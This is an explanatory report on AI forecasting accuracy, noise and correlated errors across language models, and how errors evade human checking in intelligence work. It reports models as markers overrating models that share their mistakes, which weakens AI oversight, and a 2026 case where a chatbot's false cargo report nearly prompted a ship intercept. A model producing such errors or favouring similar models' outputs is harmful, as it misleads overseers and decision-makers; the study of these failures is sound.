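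Live questions avoid leakage because forecasts are due before the outcome exists, but results are slow to arrive. A new system takes 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard. Some researchers therefore still test models on past events, under tighter control. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), for example, uses 230 past events and withholds both the outcomes and the market's probabilities. Using past events gives faster results, but withholding information can't remove anything the model learned in training.

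### The standing of AI systems in late 2026

A few years ago, language models forecast much less accurately than the best human forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores (lower is better) from a 2024 study of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.136 for the best language model without access to the crowd's forecast. Lu found in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) that, across 464 questions, the leading models had overtaken the crowd but remained well behind expert forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

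AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench is the institute's live test, and it has two types of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

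"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally accurate". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would often produce a gap at least as large as the one observed (p = 0.41). The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16, which is stronger evidence of a real human lead, though still not statistically significant.

**The old human baseline.** Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later ones. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a human record that stays fixed. The institute accepts that its estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's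 *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) also objects that early claims of parity relied on dataset questions, on which forecasters can do well by looking up old figures. In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system was slightly ahead on those too.

The market questions pose a more awkward problem because forecasters receive the current market price. That price is already a good forecast, so a system that copied it would do well. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 ForecastBench entrants as of 11 August. Of those with enough finished market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so their parity on these questions partly means that both had learned when to leave the price unchanged.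 There is some reason to trust the price. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million finished questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a cleaner comparison, because people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same live questions in the same season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, have three days for each question, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so that a bot can't join the team through luck on the questions that count. It then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. For a question with a fixed list of answers, the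 score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below translates each average into probabilities:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent for the bots if the Pros gave the outcome 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
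| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual Pros have kept a slight edge, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that in late August they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in the spring, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

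These results put the best AI systems about level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months and have clear answers, but a clear AI lead remains unproven. Most of the leading bots are specialised systems, so a user who types a question into a chatbot may get a worse forecast. In the spring tournament, the best bot that Metaculus built from a single prompt and one model, GPT-5.1 at high effort, came 18th of 173. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. Metaculus also ran eight models at both normal and higher reasoning effort, and all eight forecast better at the higher setting.

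### Different misses

Forecasters with similar average scores can make different kinds of errors. In the spring tournament, the Pros had the better forecast on 64 per cent of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were close. Large margins usually occur when one side gave a very low probability to what happened, which suggests that the Pros made fewer mistakes but some larger ones. Metaculus also found that the bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though each group of questions was small.

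Examples that Metaculus has published from earlier seasons suggest that bots favour the status quo, although people often accuse models of expecting too much change. The Pros gave a 78 per cent chance that Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, partly because he had gone in the previous two years, and the bots gave 20 per cent. He didn't attend, so the Pros scored 0.61 and the bots 0.04 (lower is better). Metaculus says that the bots had put more weight on the status quo. The prompt for its own bots tells them that good forecasters do this because the world usually changes slowly. A model's lean towards or away from change may therefore come from its instructions, and a user could alter it by changing one sentence in the prompt.

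Poor use of new evidence is a better-supported weakness, at least in older and smaller models. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave news to models based on DeepSeek-R1 and checked whether their forecasts moved the right way. The models did better when asked directly which way the news pointed than when researchers compared their probabilities before and after it, so a model could often judge the direction of the evidence without reflecting it in its forecast. Showing the models what human forecasters currently thought, which is strong evidence, made no measurable difference. The many ForecastBench entrants that did worse than the market price they were given may have a related problem.

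People and models share at least one bias, as Alexander notes that the top human and AI forecasters both keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one, so the forecast had a Brier score of about 0.90. Averaging the human and AI forecasts wouldn't have helped, because both were too low.

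Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to the economy if the opposition wins. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that the models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder. If the opposition wins because the economy is already failing, a correct conditional forecast doesn't show whether the opposition's policies do harm. Nobody can rerun a real election, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

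Conditional forecasts and explanations make up a good part of an analyst's work. Of the 3,881 judgements that Mandel and Barnes found in the Canadian reports, 15 per cent were conditional forecasts and 25 per cent were explanations, but Mandel and Barnes scored neither kind. The best evidence on both analysts and models therefore leaves out the kind of reasoning in which Gogleva and colleagues saw models repair a network but blame the wrong fault.

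### What a model means by 90 per cent

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score, say 0.08, even if one is well calibrated and the other is better informed but overconfident. So even if an AI system matches superforecasters overall, events it rates 90 per cent likely may happen at a different rate from events they rate 90 per cent likely. A user needs the system's calibration curve to judge how far to trust a particular probability.

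On factual questions, "confident" can mean very different levels of reliability in different models. Under Artificial Analysis' instruction to answer only if confident, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were wrong about five times as often as Gemini 4 Argon's, so Gemini's threshold for "confident" is apparently much higher. On reasoning questions, stated confidence can be completely unreliable, as Jev's was on the edited conjunction problem.

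In principle, users could correct a model's probabilities as Mandel and Barnes corrected the analysts', but they would need a few hundred scored forecasts from the same model on similar questions. Mandel and Barnes had six years of forecasts from one small team. A model may be replaced within months, and its successor may need a different correction, possibly in the opposite direction.

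## Whether errors cancel out: inconsistency and shared mistakes

Averaging estimates may cancel out errors that no one can correct individually. If ten analysts estimate the size of a foreign army, some will guess too high and others too low, and the average may be closer to the true size than most of their estimates. But if all ten make the same mistake, the average will contain it too.

### Scatter between people

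The total error in a set of judgements splits into bias and noise:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In this equation, bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their scatter. Suppose an agency's estimates of an army are 3,000 soldiers too high on average, with noise of 4,000. In thousands, the mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. An agency with no bias and noise of 5,000 would have the same mean squared error. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman calls the equation trivial but important, and suspects that noise often does more damage than bias. Noise attracts less attention because nobody can see it in a single judgement.

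Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, reviewed in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), describes three kinds of noise. Level noise is variation between people's average judgements, as when one judge gives longer sentences on average than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on shoplifters. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case. For example, fingerprint examiners have changed their opinions when they saw the same prints again weeks later.

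An organisation can measure its noise by giving the same realistic cases to several people who do the same job and comparing their answers. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit, and it can be done without knowing the right answers. At one insurance company, the median difference between the premiums that two underwriters set for the same policy was 55 per cent, as if one had quoted £8,000 and the other £14,000. For claims adjusters it was 43 per cent. Kahneman and his co-authors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they would expect between experts, and the median answer was 10 per cent. An interview in McKinsey Quarterly describes a similar exercise at an investment firm, where two analysts' valuations based on the same data differed by 44 per cent on average.

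### Scatter within and between models

A noise audit of a language model is easy, because the user only has to ask the same question again. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, it should always pick the most probable token and so give the same answer every time, but in practice the answer sometimes changes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this on 500 American appeal cases in which one judge had dissented. An AI model summarised each case, changing the names and including the best arguments for each side. The researchers then asked three models from 2024 which side should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero.

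Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers at least once in 10.6 per cent of the cases, GPT-4o in 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50.4 per cent. One possible reason is that computers round numbers slightly differently when they do the same sums in a different order, which can change the token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to each argument. Real judges had also disagreed on these cases, but a client who saw only one answer wouldn't know that the next run might favour the other side.

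Newer models still give inconsistent answers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which models gave different outputs to identical requests, even on settings meant to prevent this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna marked 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71 of them. Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, changed its verdict on only about 3 per cent of items over five passes through a set of marked exam answers. It gave each of those items a probability close to 50 per cent, so a user could have told from the probabilities which verdicts were unstable.

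Harmless changes of wording can also alter a model's decisions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added slang and other informal touches to texts that models had to judge. A single type of change altered about 2 per cent of a GPT model's decisions, while one type altered 12 per cent of a Llama model's. Newer and larger models were generally more consistent.

Different models can disagree with each other much more than one model disagrees with itself. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, had three models score the same outputs. Scores varied two to four times as much between the models as they did when one model repeated its scoring ten times. Part of this was level noise, which is a difference in how leniently the models score on average. On one measure, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.90 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.82.

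People may still be noisier than models. On the legal questions in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), people disagreed with each other much more than models did, even when the researchers varied the models, their settings and the wording of the prompts. But consistent answers can be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three models to pick out the genes that met a statistical threshold. The models usually returned identical lists each time, so they would have done very well in a noise audit, yet some of those lists had no genes in common with the correct one.

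### What averaging removes

If an agency averages n estimates whose scatter is independent, the error becomes

mean squared error = bias² + noise²/n

Averaging 16 estimates reduces the error in the army example from 25 to 9 + 1 = 10. Averaging a million would still leave an error of about 9, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, confirmed this for the language model o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each question in a difficult science test and averaged the probabilities the model gave each option across groups of up to 32 answers. The variance (noise squared) fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same.

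They also measured what share of the errors came from noise in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The share was larger on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this result. To check, the researchers split each model's answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but more of their error was noise. Among the Qwen3 models, the share of error from noise fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Averaging may therefore help most on long, difficult problems, which are also the most expensive to run many times.

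Averaging has practical limits too. An AI agent can't average an email it has already sent with others it might have sent. An average score can also land on either side of a cut-off, so steadier scores don't guarantee steadier decisions. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how AI systems handle complaints, found that averaging repeated scores made decisions barely more stable.

Whether an error counts as bias depends on what is being averaged. An agency that runs one model a hundred times and averages the results keeps all of that model's tendencies. If it averages several models instead, the tendencies peculiar to each should partly cancel, as the differences between lenient and strict judges do. Models often differ more from each other than a single model does from run to run, so averaging several seems a better use of the money, but it can't remove the many mistakes they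 share.

### The same wrong answers

Models' answers to Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal questions were an early sign of shared mistakes. Each model agreed with the court's decision about half the time, between 46 and 54 per cent. If their errors had been unrelated, any two models would have agreed about half the time, but they agreed on 70 to 79 per cent of answers. The AI-written summaries may have made one side sound stronger than it did in court, which would have pushed every model toward that side.

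*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked at much larger sets of answers. One came from Helm, a public leaderboard with the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

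Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because examiners often include one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, and people would tend to choose it too. More worryingly, pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The models on these leaderboards are now old, but the trend suggests that better models won't automatically make more independent errors.

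Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure. Kappa ignores which wrong answer each model gave, so Goel's team counted agreement only when two models favoured the same option, and took account of the probability each gave to it. For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and questions with m options, the agreement expected by chance is then

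expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

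Similar models also overrate each other, since a marker that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. Qwen2.5-72B, marking without an answer key, judged that the small Qwen2.5-7B was right 71 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and Llama 51. Each of the nine models that acted as markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

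### Shared errors in forecasts

The multiple-choice tests don't resemble an analyst's work much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast to get its error, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models' errors. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

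These questions closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models' training data probably included some of the outcomes. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the questions as likely leaks because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78, so leakage doesn't seem to have produced the high correlation, though the check would miss a question whose outcome was in the training data of only one or two of the models.

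A bigger problem is that forecasters who make no mistakes can have highly correlated errors on this measure. Suppose two people who have never met each give a 30 per cent chance to 100 events, and 30 happen. Both forecasts are 70 points too low for those 30 events and 30 points too high for the other 70, so their errors correlate perfectly even though both people are perfectly calibrated. Some of the 0.77 must come from uncertainty that nobody could have removed. Spiro didn't measure the correlation between people on the same questions, so the gap between models and people could be much smaller than it appears.

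All three models shared a bias towards "yes", overestimating its chance by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Across five topics, Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the size of this bias and the bias in Metaculus users' forecasts from before ChatGPT's release. On technology questions, for example, people and models were both about 25 points too high. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. With only five topics, a correlation that high could be chance (p = 0.053), and for questions that closed after ChatGPT's release the correlation was −0.28. If Spiro is right, though, consulting a model is a poor way for people to discover their shared mistakes.

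### How many opinions are there really?

A standard formula converts a group of correlated opinions into the number of independent ones that would be worth as much. Suppose n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and each pair of forecasters has a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent forecasters it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

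effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 therefore count as 10/2.8, or about 3.6. With a correlation of 0.77, they count as 10/7.93, or 1.3. The table gives the effective number for groups of different sizes:

| Correlation between errors | 3 opinions | 10 opinions | 100 opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
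| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

However large the group, the effective number can't exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.2 that limit is 5, so even a modest overlap makes most of a large group redundant. (Spiro says that the three models count as about 1.3, but that is the limit for any number of models. For three, this formula gives 1.2.)

The third row of correlations comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given was counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared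 with 71.8 per cent for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. If their errors had been independent, the vote should have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence that an answer was correct. All nine models agreed on 319 of the questions, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Using models from different developers barely helped, because the average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and 0.44 between models from the same one. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more alike.

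A larger panel has the same weakness. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gave 32 models, including Grok 4.6, three tests of this kind. All 32 were wrong together on 38 questions in one test, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors had been independent, the expected number in each test would have been far below one. According to the study, some of any group's errors cluster because some questions are harder than others. Kohli adjusted for difficulty, using how much people disagreed about each question, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. But some questions, such as the grid puzzles, are hard for models without being hard for people, so that adjustment may be too small.

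Kohli estimates that panels of people, simulated by drawing ten human answers to each question, count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is biased in favour of people because it treats the majority's answer as correct, so a mistake that most people share isn't counted.

Unreliable human answers can also make models look more alike than they are. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three models compared pairs of AI answers. All three disagreed with the human verdict in 15.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 3.5 per cent expected if their disagreements had been unrelated. But each human verdict was a single user's vote. If that user preferred the answer most readers would call worse, three competent models would all appear to be wrong. When the researchers pooled many votes to decide which of two AI systems was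 better, the three models reached the same wrong conclusion in only one of 23 comparisons.

### One model at a hundred desks

Correlation matters even when nobody takes an average. Imagine 100 analysts' desks in different ministries and allied countries, all asked whether a particular state is about to attack. Each desk is wrong 5 per cent of the time. In one world their errors are unrelated, and in the other they all pass on the answer of the same model:

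| | Unrelated errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of desks that are wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 99.4% | 5% |
| Chance that at least 20 are wrong | About 1 in 10 million | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | Practically zero | 5% |

An audit of any single desk would find the same accuracy whether the desks' errors were unrelated or came from a shared model. Which is more dangerous depends on how errors cause harm. If one mistaken desk could start a war by itself, the shared model would be much safer, because 95 per cent of the time no desk would be wrong. But governments usually compare several assessments before they act. With unrelated errors, about 95 desks would contradict the five that were wrong. With a shared model, whenever one desk was wrong, all of them would be, so none would contradict the mistake.

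Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated it in hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm instead ranked them with a language model picked at random from the 20, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, and good recruiters would have rejected them too. But when models share errors, an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm is more likely to be wrongly rejected by the others.

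Real desks would fall between the two worlds, because they would word their questions differently and get different random runs. Whether this variation helps depends on why the model is wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness inside a learning system from errors caused by the data it learned from. Fresh runs can give different answers when the cause is randomness, and some will be right, but if the data lack something, every system trained on them may fail on the same questions.

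Their proof uses a rare type of case. Suppose it makes up one case in 1,000. A training set of 1,000 cases then has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no examples of it, in which case no system trained on that set can learn to recognise it, however many are trained. With 3,000 cases, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The proof concerns simple classifiers that sort cases into two groups, but an unusual kind of military deception could be missing from language models' training text in the same way. If it were, asking the model again from each of the 100 desks wouldn't reveal the deception.

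Human agencies don't make independent errors either. They recruit from the same universities, read each other's reports and share sources, as American agencies shared Curveball. This is a good reason to reject the first column of the table as a description of the present. If the errors of human desks have a correlation of 0.2, 100 desks count as about 5 independent opinions. Moving them all to models with a correlation of 0.77 would reduce that to 1.3, a real loss but much smaller than a fall from 100 to 1. On a question like Iraq's weapons, where most agencies began from the same presumption, the human correlation may have been far above 0.2, which would make the loss smaller still.

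But a shared model would read the same reports from the same informant, so it would add its own biases to any errors in them. If the CIA, the Department of Energy and the State Department had all asked one model about the aluminium tubes, they might never have disagreed.

A developer can correct an error in a shared model everywhere at once, whereas persuading 100 desks of analysts to drop a shared assumption could take years. But somebody has to notice the error first, and that is harder when every desk gives the same answer.

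An agency that wants a second opinion should therefore consider both how accurate it is and how it is likely to be wrong. By the formula, two equally accurate opinions count as 1.1 independent opinions if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and as 1.5 if the correlation is 0.3. Judging by the grid puzzles and the management pitches, a person may be a better partner for a model than another model, although people and models share some blind spots. The person's opinion adds less if she sees the model's answer before forming it.

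## How errors get past the people who check

Ministers rarely read an analyst's first draft. Managers and colleagues usually read it before they do, so the number of errors that reach a minister depends on how many the analyst makes and how many her colleagues catch. If a share e of drafts contain a serious error, and checkers catch a share c of those errors, the share of finished reports that are still wrong is

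slip-through rate = e × (1 − c)

Suppose 5 per cent of an analyst's drafts are wrong and her colleagues catch 80 per cent of the errors. Then 1 per cent of her finished reports are wrong. Now suppose a model's drafts are also wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the same colleagues catch only half of its errors. Then 2.5 per cent of the finished reports are wrong, even though the model and the analyst are equally reliable. If the model made half as many errors as the analyst and her colleagues still caught only half of them, 1.25 per cent of its finished reports would be wrong, which is still worse than hers. Her colleagues would have to catch 60 per cent of the model's errors to bring that down to 1 per cent.

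Checkers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a report is different from scanning a suitcase, but a colleague who found nothing wrong in the last fifty drafts may well read the next one less carefully.

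### Rules about sources and doubt

The American intelligence agencies' main written standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Director of National Intelligence issued it in 2007, after the failure of the 2002 Iraq estimate, and revised it in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain they are and why, distinguish information from their own assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. The directive also assigns probabilities to some common words, so "likely" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance, "very likely" means 80 to 95, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99.

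The rule about sources should expose an invented document if somebody tries to open it. It is weaker when a model misreports a real document, because the reference looks fine until a reader compares it with the claim. The rule also works partly by making the analyst ask herself where a claim came from. If a model writes the sentence about sources for her, the report may comply with the directive without anyone having asked that question. The rule about uncertainty has a similar gap, because a reader can't tell from one report whether a model that writes "likely" in the right places is well calibrated.

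People also find the standards hard to apply consistently. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people use a marking scheme based on the directive to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual markers' scores were unreliable despite their training, so a single supervisor with a checklist is a weak check on anyone's work. Averages across several markers were much more reliable, and the researchers recommend using at least three.

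### Second readers and devil's advocates

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ a paper with nine major errors planted in it. The reviewers found 2.58 of them on average, or 29 per cent. Training made little difference. If colleagues caught errors in intelligence reports at that rate, a 5 per cent error rate in drafts would fall to 3.6 per cent in finished reports.

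Reviewers don't have time to check everything, so they look where they expect mistakes. Human authors' weak spots are fairly predictable, but Schneier and Sanders argued that people can't easily foresee where a model will go wrong, so experience helps reviewers less with models. Spot checks are also a poor way to find a few isolated errors. If 2 of a report's 40 references are fabricated and a reviewer opens 5 at random, she has only a 24 per cent chance of opening a fabricated one. A human author who invents one source has probably been careless or dishonest elsewhere, so the reviewer may notice other problems. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, by contrast, good models often failed on one version of a question and got three near-identical versions right every time.

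A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the group's conclusion. Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's advice alone. But in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a person who really disagreed prompted better thinking than someone playing devil's advocate.

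A model can write the opposing case in seconds, without the career risk an analyst might face. This could expose an assumption that everyone in the office shares. But the model will write a fluent case against a correct conclusion as readily as against a wrong one, so the analyst still has to judge which case is better. Devil's advocates also tend to attack the interpretation of the evidence rather than the evidence itself, so if a fact in the file is false, both sides may argue from it.

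### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's remedy for early fixation was the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side. She works along each row, marking whether that evidence is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help her choose, so she sets it aside. She prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour, and checks how far her conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong.

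Experiments have given this method little support, although it sounds sensible and agencies have taught it for years. In *Confirmation bias in complex analyses* (2008), Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias only in people with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested 50 working analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). Half had just learned the method, and half used whatever approach they liked. All estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, a problem with a correct answer. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate overall. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined these analysts' written work and found that those trained in the method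 hadn't followed all its steps.

A short exercise with numbers may not be a fair test of a method designed for ambiguous evidence that accumulates over months. In the same experiment, though, the researchers cut the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts.

The method might be more useful for checking models than for checking people. It requires the analyst to work out what each explanation predicts, and the models in Gogleva and colleagues' gene experiments did much better when the researchers did this step for them. An analyst who filled in the table herself might therefore get better conclusions from a model, but this hasn't been tested on real files.

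But the table offers little protection against fabrication. Suppose a model's output wrongly lists centrifuge parts among a ship's cargo. That item conflicts with every innocent explanation of the voyage, so it will count for more than anything else in the table and make the wrong conclusion look better supported. Heuer told analysts to reconsider the items on which their conclusion depends, but an analyst will go back to the original document only if she already suspects the item.

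### A false report about a Chinese ship

Something similar apparently happened in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions, so the details below are those sources' accounts, not official findings.

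An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

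Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials did not look closely at the report until then. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) notes that CNN's story also doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the mistake. So we can't tell whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a real entry in the manifest.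 The difference matters for prevention, because asking the question again in a new conversation might have exposed an invention, while a misreading could have come out the same each time.

Directive 203's rule about sources might have helped, because a commander who read that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have had an obvious reason to ask for the manifest. The officials apparently learned of the AI's role only when they investigated. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the sources also told CNN that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles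 to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

**Polished prose.** The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Tiredness or carelessness often affects a person's writing as well as their reasoning, so a busy manager can use spelling mistakes, missing dates and muddled paragraphs as a rough guide to which drafts need a closer look. Suppose 60 per cent of wrong drafts and 20 per cent of sound ones look sloppy. By closely reading only the sloppy drafts, she could find up to 60 per cent of the wrong ones while studying about a fifth of the total. If a model tidies every draft first, she will find almost no errors this way.

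In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. The tasks and the marking scheme both changed between rounds, so the study can't isolate the effect of good writing. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) came closer in *What large language models know and what people think they know* by varying the length of models' explanations. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

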